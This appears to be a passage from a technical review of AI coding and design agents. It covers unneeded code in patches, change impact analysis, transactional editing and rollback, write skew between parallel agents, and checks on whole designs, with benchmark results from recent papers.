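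Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified tasks (80.6% and 81.4%), but Gemini left an average of 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task, compared with 0.34 for Claude.

On DeepSWE, where most tasks add features, code made up 58% of the extra edits. By the basic test, about a fifth of both agents' and developers' code blocks were unneeded. Models that solved more of these tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code, a pattern that did not appear on SWE-bench Verified.

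### Removing unneeded code afterwards

The tests that decide whether a benchmark task is solved aren't available in ordinary work, so Goel and colleagues tried ways to clean up an agent's patch without them. In a self-audit, a model reviews the finished patch and drops every block it can't justify. In pruning, software removes a block whenever the available tests still pass without it. They judged the results by the stricter check.

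| Method | Unneeded blocks removed | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Rechecked patches that still passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's own tests | 66.5% | 39.6% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

The self-audit missed almost two thirds of the unneeded blocks but rarely broke anything. Pruning found about twice as many unneeded blocks as the self-audit did, but more than half of what it removed was needed. Even with the project's tests, pruning broke about one working patch in nine. The comparison is rough because the self-audit covered 6,345 patches, while pruning covered only the 2,495 where the agent had tests that software could rerun reliably.

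Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed reduced the number of code blocks by only 2%. The agent had already written most of the unneeded code by then.

Pruning usually went wrong on code whose behaviour neither the agent's tests nor the project's tests covered. The self-audit is therefore safer to run automatically, while pruning is better suited to listing blocks for a person to review.

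## Finding everything an edit affects

Before an agent can correct the shop's invoice code, it has to find out that the invoice code depends on `discount`. Software engineers call this change impact analysis. Most methods first list the elements that an edit might affect, then decide which of them need to change.

### Following links from the changed element

The basic algorithm keeps a list of elements whose dependents it has not yet checked. The list starts with only the elements the edit changed.

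1. Take an element off the list and follow its links to everything that may depend on it.
2. Decide whether each of these candidates needs an edit, needs only a check, or has nothing to do with the change.
3. If what a candidate passes on to other elements will change, add it to the list.
4. Stop when the list is empty.

The third step determines how far the search goes. Once the agent has corrected the invoice code, a €200 order costs €180 again, so nothing that uses the invoice total needs to change. But if a function only passes the discount to its callers, the callers might need an edit even though the function doesn't, so the search has to continue to them.

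Suppose the shop's code has seven elements: `discount`, which now returns 0.10 instead of 10, and the six below.

| Element | Link that software can follow | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice code | Calls `discount` | Edit |
| Wholesale class | Has its own version of `discount` | Edit |
| Nightly export | Calls `discount` | Edit |
| Customer lookup | `discount` calls it | Nothing |
| Invoice email | Calls the invoice code | Check only |
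| Cap in the settings file | None | Edit |

Precision is the share of flagged elements that need an edit. Recall is the share of elements needing an edit that the search flagged. The F₁ score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Search | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Recall | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step along every link | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
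| Two steps along every link | 5 | 3 | 60% | 75% | 67% |
| Two steps, then read each candidate and keep only those that need an edit | 3 | 3 | 100% | 75% | 86% |

Low precision wastes effort and makes over-editing more likely, while low recall leads to under-editing. Reading the candidates carefully can raise precision to 100%, but it can't find affected parts that the search missed, such as the cap.

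### Why links flag too much and too little

The number of candidates grows quickly with distance. If every element has five dependents and none overlap, three steps reach 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 elements. Heavily used elements, or hubs, make this worse. In a real shop, the login page and the address book would also use the customer lookup, so a search that followed links in both directions would soon flag both.

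A link between two elements also doesn't show which property of one the other uses. Using smaller elements helps with this, but it can make the search miss some effects. According to the documentation for JRipples, a tool for tracing changes through object-oriented programs, working with individual methods instead of whole classes improves precision, especially for small changes, but may lower recall.

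Oliva (2023), in *Sobre a Conexão entre Dependências Estruturais e Mudanças no Software*, concluded that structural dependencies, such as calls, don't seem to be the main factor in how changes spread through software. Oliva recommends that programming tools use other information as well.

### Refining the candidates with a language model

*From Seed to Scope* (Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) presents RIPPLE, a technique that starts from one changed method and the bug report behind it. RIPPLE first widens the search using dependencies and records of which methods have changed together in the past. A language model then plans the change and narrows the candidates. RIPPLE's F₁ score was 39.7% to 380.8% higher, in relative terms, than those of earlier techniques, but it was still only 25.0%, with a precision of 28.2% and a recall of 36.3%.

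In *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026) built a similar system called katIA and a more careful test set of 263 bug fixes from 22 Java projects. Three researchers sorted the 1,931 changed elements by hand into 498 that fixed the bug itself (seeds), 1,327 that had to change as a consequence, and 106 unrelated ones. Each seed led to about 2.7 further changes on average, although the set leaves out fixes that had no consequences elsewhere.

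katIA collects everything directly linked to the seeds, such as the methods that call them and the methods they call. A language model then receives the seeds, the bug report and this list, and can remove elements or add new ones. One version uses a single prompt. The other divides the work among three agents, which gather evidence, refine the list and format the answer.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F₁ |
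|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | 15.8% | 23.5% | 14.6% |
| Links, then one prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.9% | 23.1% | 22.4% |
| Links, then one prompt to Qwen3 Coder Plus | 32.2% | 28.6% | 25.2% |
| Links, then three Gemini 2.5 Flash agents | 32.9% | 33.8% | 29.1% |

Each figure is an average over the bug fixes, so the F₁ scores can't be calculated from the other two columns. With one prompt, Gemini doubled the precision but slightly lowered the recall, probably because it discarded some real dependents along with the false alarms. The three agents raised recall by more than ten percentage points. They took about 11 seconds and cost about 0.6 US cents per fix, compared with 0.6 seconds and 0.05 cents for the single prompt. Stengg and colleagues did not test whether the gain came from dividing the work or from making more calls to the model.

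The three agents reached an F₁ score of 33.3% under the looser name matching used for RIPPLE, which scored 25.0%. The comparison is rough because RIPPLE was tested on 100 different sets of changes and predicts only methods.

Even the best version of katIA missed about two thirds of the affected elements, partly because the model could not open the project's files. Some of the affected elements were also new methods that the developers had to create, so no link could lead to them yet.

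The correct answers are uncertain. When the three researchers labelled the same 100 sets of changes, any two of their lists of affected elements overlapped by 51% on average (the elements on both lists divided by the elements on either). This corresponds to an F₁ score of about 68%. The researchers also had an easier task than katIA, since they were sorting changes that developers had already made.

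Language models did far worse without a list of candidates. In *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025) asked GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini to predict the affected code from the change. The median F₁ score was 0%, so the models identified none of the affected code for at least half of the changes.

F₁ gives precision and recall equal weight, even though a missed dependent can leave the design inconsistent, while a false alarm may only give an agent a little extra reading. *DRILS* (2026) describes a system in which language models find the written requirements that a change affects. The system's F₁ score was 83.1% when the model that makes the final selection did not know where the change was, and 80.9% when it did. The researchers still favoured giving the model the location because it then found more of the affected requirements.

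### Comparing two versions of a design

At the payment service WeChat Pay, developers describe each transaction in diagrams and rule tables, and an AI agent writes the code from them. When someone edits the design, the agent has to know which code must follow. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Ripple to Boundary*, calculate this with hashes, which are short fingerprints of data that change when the data change. The hash of a design element n is

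H(n) = Hash(type, properties, H(c₁), …, H(cₖ)),

where c₁ to cₖ are the elements it uses. A change to one rule therefore changes the hash of every diagram that uses the rule, directly or indirectly.

The software compares the hashes from before and after the edit, skips everything that still matches, and follows the mismatches down to the cause. In one example, a rule's minimum score rises from 60 to 70, and the comparison identifies two affected transactions. For each one, the agent receives the existing code, the new design and the chain of causes, with instructions to change nothing else.

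Bai and colleagues report that the comparison found every chain of causes in their trials, and that the agent updated the code for more than ten real diagrams without unintended changes. They describe the evaluation as qualitative and have not yet compared the method with an agent that does its own searching.

The method can find only dependencies that the design records. It also flags everything above a changed property, whether or not the change matters there. The links cannot form a loop, because each hash is calculated from the ones below it. Four walls joined around a room form a loop, so the method would need adapting to trace the joints in a building model.

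*A Building as a Repository* (Kuklev, 2026) describes KIR, a system that stores a building as a short program, which software turns into a model in the design application Revit. Comparing two versions of a building produces a list of what changed and what else is affected, with a reason for each item. In one test, the list contained one changed element, a door, and four affected ones.

KIR also uses these dependencies when two agents have edited the same building. It combines their edits only if the two sets of edited elements and dependents don't overlap. If they do overlap, or if KIR can't work out all the dependencies, it reports a conflict and saves nothing. KIR also flags missing data in its graph of the finished building, so that agents can see the gaps. If a door's wall is missing, for example, the graph keeps the link and marks it as unresolved.

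In the wall example, KIR would still miss important dependents, the rooms that the wall bounds. It does not recheck them after the wall moves because it has no index from walls to rooms. Kuklev has planned but not run a comparison between agents that use KIR and agents that write Revit code directly.

### Searches, rules and a fixed order of work

An agent may not look for dependents on its own, so some systems start the search for it. *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a search for callers, tests and documentation that runs before a coding agent changes a function's inputs, deletes a source file, or replaces a whole file in a way that changes or removes definitions. The agent then decides which results matter and keeps notes on what remains to be done.

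In an illustrative example, a function called `load_config` gains a required input for the text encoding. The search finds a service, a command-line program, a test and a README file that may need to change. The agent updates the service and records that the command-line program still needs attention.

Edits that change only a function's body normally don't trigger the search. The change to `discount` is one of these, so the search would not lead the agent to the invoice code.

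On a set of refactoring tasks, StateHarness raised the share of follow-up checks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed from 87.0% to 95.4%. The gains came from imports (82.7% to 94.4%) and documentation (90.9% to 100%), while calls to changed functions stayed at 93.3%. On another benchmark, it increased the share of bugs fixed from 35.1% to 39.5%, but also regressions from 16 to 23. Zou and colleagues compared the whole system with an ordinary agent, so these results don't show how much the search contributed.

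Software can also follow rules that state what each type of edit affects. *CityCode* (Sun, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses such rules for 3D city models. When an agent edits a road, for example, the software updates the road network, the city blocks and the links between roads and buildings. The agent doesn't have to find what its edit affects, but someone has to write the rules for each type of edit in advance.

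*City Editing* (Liu, Quan et al., 2026) uses a fixed order of work instead of an explicit graph. Its agents edit areas first, then lines, then points. If a planner enlarges a park, the agents set the park's boundary before they adjust the paths and then the street furniture. Software checks each step, and the agents retry a failed step up to three times.

With the small language model LLaMA-3-8B, this raised the share of area edits that ran without errors or invalid geometry from 70.6% to 97.9%. The gain for line edits was smaller, from 90.6% to 94.7%. These scores don't show whether the paths and benches changed to match the park, because the benchmark measures edits to points, lines and areas separately. The fixed order also makes it hard to change the park boundary in response to a problem with a path.

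### Whether agents need a dependency graph

Bai and colleagues argue that language models can't reliably trace every consequence through a complex graph, and that software should calculate the full list for the models. The best evidence for the opposing view comes from Lin and colleagues, who compared two agents on 274 bug reports. Codex searches the text of the code, while LocAgent uses a graph of it. Each had to name the functions that needed fixing. Codex's first five suggestions included all of them in 83.2% of the tasks, compared with 59.5% for LocAgent.

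They then added comments to the code that gave Codex some of the same structural information, such as which functions call each function. The table shows how often Codex's first five suggestions included every function that needed fixing.

| Comments added to the code | 274 tasks, smaller codebases | 500 tasks, larger codebases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 61.9% |
| Calls in both directions, inheritance and imports | 85.4% | 63.1% |
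| The same, plus data flow and settings | 85.4% | 62.9% |
| Only links back to callers and other dependents | 82.4% | 63.3% |

The basic comments improved results by one or two percentage points and increased the text the model read by about 10%. They also roughly halved the variation between repeated runs on a sample of the smaller codebases. Adding data flow and settings helped the agent solve a few tasks with indirect dependencies (3 of the 274 and 15 of the 500), but the extra comments sometimes drew it towards hubs unrelated to the bug. In larger codebases, links back to callers were enough.

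However, finding the source of a bug is a different task from finding everything that a known edit affects. In 84% of the tasks in the smaller codebases, only one function needed fixing, so an agent could succeed without tracing any dependents. The results show that text search is a good way to find where to start, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it finds every other place that must change.

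Text search finds dependents well in code because a caller usually contains the name of the function it calls. It works less well on an IFC building model, where a room's outline can touch a wall without containing a reference to it. For building models and workbooks, it makes sense for software to calculate the dependents it can from relationships, geometry and formulas, and for the language model to judge them.

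The agent also has to see the information in the graph. In a trial of 20 tasks, Lin and colleagues gave the agent an optional tool for looking up calls, but it mostly ignored the tool and kept searching the text. Comments in the code and automatic searches avoid this problem because the agent doesn't have to request them.

*Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts* (Seedat, 2026) proposes combining the two approaches, using similarity of meaning to find the starting points and a graph to trace the effects from there. The evidence for code also supports combining them, although the results come from different models. In katIA, language models improved on a list built from links, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did poorly in the earlier study with no such list.

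### Constraints that no link records

No link leads to the settings file, so finding the cap there requires another kind of clue. One is co-change history, the record of which elements developers have changed together. If they changed `discount` 20 times and edited the settings file 8 of those times, the file scores 8/20 = 40%, which may be enough to make it a candidate.

RIPPLE uses this kind of history. katIA doesn't, so it also works on projects that have none. History can also mislead. A file that lists every release will appear related to everything, and if earlier developers usually forgot the cap, it will look unrelated.

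Searching for related names and values can also help. If the cap is called `max_reduction`, a language model could still find it by searching for "reduction", "percent" or the number 30. This gets harder when the affected text shares less wording with the edit. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (Etezadi, 2025) describes tests in which language models had to find the requirements affected by a change. The harder test sets were larger, and their change requests were less direct and shared fewer terms with the affected requirements.

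Documents can supply some of the missing connections. On industrial data not used to develop the method, the models found 85.7% of the affected requirements, and engineers had to review only 3.0% of all requirements. When the models also received relevant passages about the subject area, they found 95.8%, and the share to review rose to 3.4%. These detection rates are much higher than those for code, but the task is smaller. Two of the test sets contain 72 and 192 requirements, while a codebase may have thousands of functions.

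None of these methods can find an assumption that nobody wrote down. The engineers may have forgotten it too, as they had with the diesel engine's temperature sensor, so the remaining safeguard is to test the whole design after the edit.

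## Applying linked changes together and undoing them

An agent that knows what a change affects still has to make the edits one after another. When it moves the wall in the earlier example by 0.5 m, the corridor walls no longer fit and both room outlines are wrong until the agent corrects them. If it changes the outlines first, they disagree with the wall until the wall moves. Whatever order the agent chooses, the model is temporarily inconsistent.

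A harness that rejected every inconsistent state would therefore reject this edit at its first step. It can accept the edit if it checks only at the end, but faults then become harder to trace. A wrong room area could come from the area calculation, the outline or the wall's position, and later steps may already have used the wrong value.

One compromise is to check after every step and show the agent the results without blocking it. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the small model they had trained on their four checks. Strict success rose by 0.40 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.14 to 2.09), so the feedback may have made no difference. The model already solved about 87% of the tasks without the feedback, so a weaker model might gain more.

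### Grouping edits into a transaction

Databases handle the same problem with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect either all together or not at all. In a €100 bank transfer, one account loses the money before the other receives it, so the total is briefly wrong. The database keeps both changes provisional and checks the total at the end. It then either commits the changes, making them permanent, or rolls them back, restoring the earlier state.

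A harness can check some constraints before the commit. It can immediately reject a building file that no program can open, but it should check that a room's outline follows the wall's face only after the agent has finished editing both.

*Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to an agent's whole sequence of steps, which commits only if it completes the task and preserves every required condition. *Mnemosyne* (2026), which deals with AI-generated workflows, also requires any repair to pass the same check as the original proposal. If the repair still fails after a fixed number of rounds, the system returns to its latest restore point.

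### Saving and discarding edits to a building model

Zhang and colleagues built IfcGym, a sandbox where an agent edits IFC files. It runs each of the agent's programs on the last committed version of the model. If the program calls `commit()`, the sandbox saves the result as a new numbered snapshot. Otherwise it discards every change, so the agent can experiment or crash halfway through without damaging the file. The snapshots also allow replaying an edit or returning to an earlier version.

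This makes each program all-or-nothing, but not the whole edit, because an agent can commit the moved wall in one program and run out of rounds before it corrects the rooms. The last commit still counts as its final answer, and the four checkers examine it only after the agent has stopped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that design software could use the checkers to accept or reject edits, but someone would first have to turn the client's request into a specification.

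### Copying shared pieces before changing them

Avoiding damage to other elements is better than restoring everything with a rollback, so IfcGym's editing functions copy a point that two walls share before moving it for one of them.

Copying such points is a sensible default because elements that share a point don't necessarily belong together. *A Multi-Server Information-Sharing Environment for Cross-Party Collaboration on A Private Cloud* (2024) distinguishes IFC elements that have permanent identifiers, such as walls, from the resources they refer to, such as points. Two walls may use the same resource without being meant to change together, so the paper's system exchanges each wall and all its resources as a single unit.

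Liu, Ma, Gao and Gu (2026, *Automation in Construction*) address the same problem with a method called IFCDecoupling, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a way to modify shared references safely.

If the two walls do meet at that point, the second may also have to move. Copying leaves the agent to decide this and, if needed, move the second wall in a separate edit.

### Repairing part of an edit

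Rolling back a 30-step edit because one step failed wastes the other 29. An agent can instead repair the faulty part, but if it is free to rewrite everything, it may damage steps that were correct.

Fan, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCAD*, limit how far a repair can reach in a program that builds a CAD part. Their software links each modelling step to the later steps that use its results. When a step s looks faulty, the agent may edit only

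R(s) = {s} ∪ {steps up to h links upstream of s},

where h starts at 1 and can grow to 2. The system tries up to three repairs and runs the complete program for each, so it also tests the downstream steps that it didn't edit. If no repair passes, it keeps the current program. Rewriting the whole program remains a last resort.

Fan and colleagues measured the effect on 200 parts that an agent built from text descriptions. The recovery score is 1 if the agent fixes a failure on the first attempt, 1/2 if it does so on the second, and 0 if it never does. The regression score is the share of correct geometry that repairs removed plus the amount of wrong geometry they introduced, relative to the size of the correct part.

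| Measure | With local repair | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Regression (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Average attempts per part | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Tokens per part | 103,600 | 137,100 |
| Time per part | 241 s | 394 s |

The final shapes were only slightly better, with an average IoU of 0.364 compared with 0.345. The comparison removed both the limit on the region and the trial of several candidate repairs, so it doesn't show how much the limit alone contributed.

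The limit works better for fixing a faulty step than for handling a changed requirement. If a client widens the plate in the earlier example and a later step sets the hole positions as fixed numbers, that later step needs to be edited. TraceCAD would detect the problem only if the program failed or the picture looked wrong, and it could edit the hole step locally only after diagnosing that step as faulty.

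*ALAS* (Geng and Chang, 2025) uses a similar approach for factory schedules. When a machine breaks down, the system changes only the smallest group of affected operations, and a separate validator checks the result. If the repair passes, the system commits a new version to its log. If it fails, the system widens the group or, when that requires too many resources, recalculates the whole schedule. In a small example with five jobs on three machines, a three-unit breakdown lengthened the schedule from 19 time units to 22, so the repair added no delay beyond the breakdown itself.

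Geng and Chang report 60% lower token use and a 1.82-fold speed-up. Their overall success rate of 83.7% is less convincing, because it uses the best-performing version for each set of problems. With GPT-4o throughout, ALAS succeeded on 66.7% of the problems, slightly less than GPT-4o did on its own (68.9%). With Claude 4, ALAS raised success from 4.4% to 48.9%. None of the problems involved a design file, where a change can affect geometry as well as timing.

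### Undoing an edit that others have built on

Restoring an old snapshot is simple while one agent works alone. But suppose one agent moves the wall, a second places desks in the enlarged room, and a third changes a window on another floor. Restoring the snapshot from before the wall moved would also undo the window change. Moving only the wall back would leave the desks in a room that may now be too small for them.

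In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026) propose recording everything each task reads and writes. To undo a task, the software would reverse its changes and those of any task that had read them. This would remove the desks but keep the window. They present this as a plan for future systems, and it depends on complete records. They suggest treating everything an agent sees through its tools as read, which is safe but may undo more than necessary.

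Restoring a snapshot cannot undo every action. If an agent has already sent the revised drawing to a contractor, it can only send a correction, which database engineers call a compensating action. Codebases are easier to protect because Git, the standard version control system, lets an agent prepare changes, commit them together and return to an earlier version.

### When two correct edits exceed a shared limit

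A floor can carry another 50 kg. One agent adds a 30 kg pump and another adds a 30 kg tank, each in its own copy of the building model. Each agent checks only its own addition against the limit, so both edits pass. After the merge, the added load is 60 kg, which is 10 kg over the limit.

Database researchers call this write skew. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), which takes the idea from work by Berenson and colleagues, defines it as several transactions together breaking a constraint on the data they changed, when none of them could have broken it alone.

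Write skew differs from a lost update, in which two agents change the same item and one overwrites the other. Many databases prevent lost updates with snapshot isolation, which gives each transaction a fixed copy of the data and rejects the transaction if another has changed an item it wants to write. This doesn't stop write skew, because the pump and the tank are separate items. *TOKI* (2026) explains that preventing write skew requires a stronger guarantee, serializability. The result must match what would have happened if the agents had worked one at a time, in some order. Neither order could have produced the overloaded floor, because the second agent would have found only 20 kg left.

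Git's merge misses write skew for a similar reason, since it looks for edits to the same lines. *AgenticFlict* (2026), a large dataset of merge conflicts in changes proposed by coding agents, found that the frequency and size of such conflicts vary by agent. Research on merging also recognises conflicts in syntax, builds and program behaviour, according to *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026).

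Mraz and colleagues give an example of write skew in code. One agent finds no references to a definition and deletes it, while another sees the definition and adds a reference to it. The agents edit different files, so the merge succeeds and leaves a reference to the deleted definition.

Giving each agent its own files or elements doesn't solve the problem either. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on a live server cluster where several services were using a faulty software image. One agent had to repair the services, and the other had to create a test copy of one of them. The copying agent read the faulty image before the repair, and the repair agent had listed the services before the copy existed. The agents never wrote to the same object and both reported success, but the copy still had the faulty image.

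### Locks, rechecks and single owners

There are several ways to protect the floor:

- **Lock the load allowance.** An agent reserves the allowance before reading it, and the other agent has to wait. Locking only the pump and the tank would not help.
- **Recheck on merge.** The software checks the second edit against a model that already includes the first, finds 60 kg and rejects it.
- **Give the constraint one owner.** A single agent or program hands out the load. It grants the first 30 kg, has 20 kg left and refuses the second request.

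All of these methods require that someone has already identified the constraint. Having a single owner is the simplest method when many agents draw on a numeric limit, but it is harder to apply to a constraint that covers the whole codebase, such as "every reference has a definition".

Locks and rechecks also cause longer delays with agents than with databases, because an agent may work for minutes while a database transaction takes milliseconds. Lyu and colleagues compared the two methods on ten workloads designed to make agents interfere with one another. With no coordination, only 13% of trials passed.

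| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Locks | 1.04 times as fast | 0.81 deadlocks per trial, in which agents wait for each other's locks |
| Recheck at the end and restart after a conflict | 0.93 times as fast | 1.83 times the tokens |
| Notify affected agents and let them repair their work | 1.4 times as fast | 1.15 times the tokens |

The last method, Lyu and colleagues' own, notifies an agent when something it has read changes. The agent then decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps. The software also records how to reverse each change before making it, so it can undo changes that happened in the wrong order. Correctness stayed within 5% of that achieved by running the agents one at a time. The method relies on the agent's judgement, and in 5% of trials an inexpensive model misjudged whether a notification was relevant.

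*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) is more favourable to locks. It compared locks, snapshot isolation and no concurrency control in 900 sessions with GPT-4o, and recommends locking before reading when a wasted model run is worse than a missed contribution. An agent that can't get a lock drops the task, which avoids long waits and uses little compute but leaves the work undone.

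### Coding agents working in parallel

Mraz and colleagues tested agents working in parallel on a change to Django, a Python web framework. The agents had to remove an outdated input from a central component and update the code that used it. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and averaged the results over five runs.

Running the subtasks one at a time succeeded. Running them in parallel, while following the planned order, took about 40% less time but gave incorrect results, because agents overwrote each other's changes or relied on code that another agent had altered. Mraz and colleagues then gave the failed plan back to the planner, which added the missing dependencies. The new plan succeeded and was 1.23 times as fast as running the subtasks one at a time. That speed-up appears to cover only the repaired plan, so a team whose first parallel run failed would save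 less time or none.

In another task, the instructions already contained the important dependencies. Agents repaired earlier faults even without coordination, and finished up to 2.4 times as fast.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) tests whether patches that work separately still work together. In its example, one agent changes a shop's program to keep a temporary copy of each price and clear that copy whenever the existing update function runs. Another agent adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database without clearing the copy. After the merge, a price cut in bulk from 100 to 80 still shows as 100.

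A test counted only if it passed with each patch alone and failed with both. In 36 constructed tasks, a script changed a Django function by renaming it, adding a required input or changing the type of its result, while GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old version. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%). This shows that agents don't avoid such conflicts when they can't see the other change, but the tasks were built to cause these conflicts.

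Real changes gave almost the opposite result. Xia and colleagues took 417 pairs of accepted Django changes that touched at least one common file, and had agents redo both changes in each pair separately. Only one of 834 runs showed a new failure after the merge. An earlier version of the grading counted more failures, mainly because it ran different tests on the separate and merged patches. The low rate may not apply to unreviewed work, since developers had probably made the original changes compatible before accepting them. The selection also excluded pairs whose original patches conflicted textually.

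In the constructed tasks, telling the agent what the other change had done prevented the failure in 89 of 108 runs (82%). The message was accurate and described a finished change. Agents working at the same time could often share only a plan or unfinished code, and Xia and colleagues have not tested messages of that kind.

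## Checking the whole design before accepting an edit

A transaction keeps a faulty edit out of a design only if a check finds the fault before the commit. Each kind of check needs different information and misses different faults.

| Check | What it needs | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and schema validation | The rules of the file format | A file that won't open, or a missing or mistyped value | A valid file with the wall in the wrong place |
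| Recomputation | A compiler, CAD program or spreadsheet engine | Calls to deleted functions, failed features, formula errors | The plate whose holes end up 60 mm apart |
| Rules over relationships | General rules, and elements that software can identify | Overlapping elements, or a room below the minimum area | Conditions that nobody has turned into a rule |
| Behavioural tests | Inputs with known correct results | An invoice for €199.80 instead of €180 | Behaviour that no test covers |
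| Statement of what must and may change | A specification for this edit | A dependent left as it was, or an unrelated element changed | Dependents missing from the specification |
| Review by a model or a person | The request, the design and time to read both | A requirement that nobody wrote down | Anything the reviewer overlooks |

The table lists the checks roughly from weakest to strongest. Review comes last because a reader can notice almost any kind of fault, but it is the least predictable check.

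buildingSMART's *User Guide* describes an online service that validates IFC files. It checks the file's syntax, then whether each element has the right number and types of values, and then some further mandatory rules. Departures from common practice produce only warnings. A model can pass with a half-metre gap between two walls, because a gap doesn't make the file invalid.

An agent can also misread the result of a check. Instructions for AI agents on skills.sh warn that one common IFC validator logs problems without stopping the program. An agent that sees only that its program finished may think the file passed.

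Recomputation means compiling the code, rebuilding the CAD part or recalculating the workbook. It exposes broken references, but the sales total that an agent typed in as 1,000 stays at 1,000 without an error message. A behavioural test would catch this by changing January's sales in a copy of the workbook and checking whether the net figure changes too. The plate can be tested the same way, by changing its width and measuring the holes.

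### Clash detection and building rules

Hjelseth (2016) divides building-model checking into a model that supplies information and rules that process it. Clash detection uses one of the simplest rules, that two solid elements should not occupy the same space.

If an agent moved the wall in the earlier example without adjusting the two corridor walls, the smaller room's corridor wall would overlap the moved wall, and clash detection would report it. The larger room's corridor wall would stop half a metre short, which clash detection would miss because a gap isn't an overlap. Finding the gap takes a rule about how the walls relate, such as "joined walls must touch".

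Clash detection also reports many harmless overlaps. In an example from *Engineering as Code* (2026), a pipe passes through a wall, and the software reports a clash because the wall model has no opening there. The software has measured the overlap correctly, but the model doesn't record how the designers meant the two elements to relate. Designers learn to ignore such reports and can miss real faults among them. *Filtering of Irrelevant Clashes Detected by BIM Software* cites earlier findings that most reported clashes are harmless, and combines rules with machine learning to screen out the harmless ones.

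According to *Engineering as Code*, automated building-rule checkers rely on standardised names to recognise the elements they test, so someone may have to rework a model before checking it.

Rule checks also need current data, so they should run after recomputation. If the wall moves so far that the smaller room falls below its 12-square-metre minimum, a checker that reads the old stored area of 15.0 square metres will still pass the room.

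### Comparing the design before and after

A building model might have 400 clashes before an agent touches it. If the edit removes one and adds another, the total is still 400, and 399 of them have nothing to do with the edit. The useful list is

new violations = violations after the edit − violations before it,

where the minus sign removes every violation that appears in both lists.

*Practical Challenges with Spreadsheet Auditing Tools* (2014) describes what happens without this comparison. It cites studies in which 78% to 90% of the auditing tools' findings were false alarms. Almost none of the tools let users mark a finding as false and hide it in later runs, so the same findings reappeared every time.

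To match old violations with new ones, the software needs identifiers that the edit doesn't change. In a building model, it can identify a violation by the rule broken and the permanent identifiers of the elements involved. In a spreadsheet, cell addresses work less well, because inserting a row changes the address of every cell below it and makes old problems look new. The software should also report an old violation that gets worse, such as an overlap that grows from 1 cm to 20 cm.

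The comparison has to include relationships, because comparing only shapes and values would miss an edit that removes a relationship and changes nothing else. For example, deleting the link between a door and its opening changes neither element, deleting a plate's constraints doesn't change its shape, and replacing a formula with its current value leaves the same number in the cell.

A dependent that the agent failed to update doesn't show up in the comparison either, because it looks like the rest of the untouched design. The software can find it only with the list of dependents from the impact analysis, just as it needs a list of permitted changes to find over-editing. Any fault that the client asked the agent to fix needs its own check, because the filter for old violations would hide it if it were still there.

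### What a recalculation loop adds

In a verification loop, a check returns its findings to the agent, the agent makes a repair, and the check runs again. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) measured the effect of such a loop in a business agent built by Dastidar's own company, Leni.

Claude Opus 4.6 edits a workbook through a library that doesn't calculate formulas. LibreOffice then recalculates the file, and a small language model trained for this job checks the new values against the task. If it finds a discrepancy, Claude corrects the workbook. The loop runs at most twice.

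On 400 isolated spreadsheet requests, the agent scored 91.25%, compared with 80.25% for Claude alone on the public leaderboard. The prompt and the rest of the harness, which already had Claude check its own work, accounted for 9.5 of the 11 percentage points gained. The loop ran on 397 of the 400 tasks and added the other 1.5 points by correcting six that would otherwise have failed.

| | Workbook right | Workbook wrong |
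|---|---|---|
| Checker accepted it | 357 | 32 |
| Checker objected | 0 | 8, of which Claude repaired 6 |

The checker caught only 8 of the 40 wrong workbooks, but it raised no false alarms. Of the workbooks it accepted, 8.2% were wrong, compared with 10.1% before the check. Dastidar has not yet worked out whether the 32 misses came from the comparison, the recalculation or a misunderstanding of the task.

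When Claude did the comparison instead of the small model, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. This fits the idea that models are poor judges of their own work, but the result comes from a single run with very few rescues. Dastidar also didn't test another large model that had not written the workbook, so the small model's training may explain the difference.

### Reminders, self-checks and separate critics

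*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to coding agents. It tested seven models on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with three attempts per task. The agents ran a recognisable check after only 6.2% to 13.6% of the turns in which they edited files.

The table shows the change in accuracy, averaged over the seven models, and the cost relative to the same agents with no added check.

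| Added check | Designs | Terminal-Bench, points | SWE-bench Verified, points | Relative cost on each benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08; 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminder during the work | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12; 0.85–0.89 |
| Self-check before finishing | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76; 1.48–1.56 (designs that reject the first result) |
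| Review by a separate critic | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25; 1.00–1.04 |

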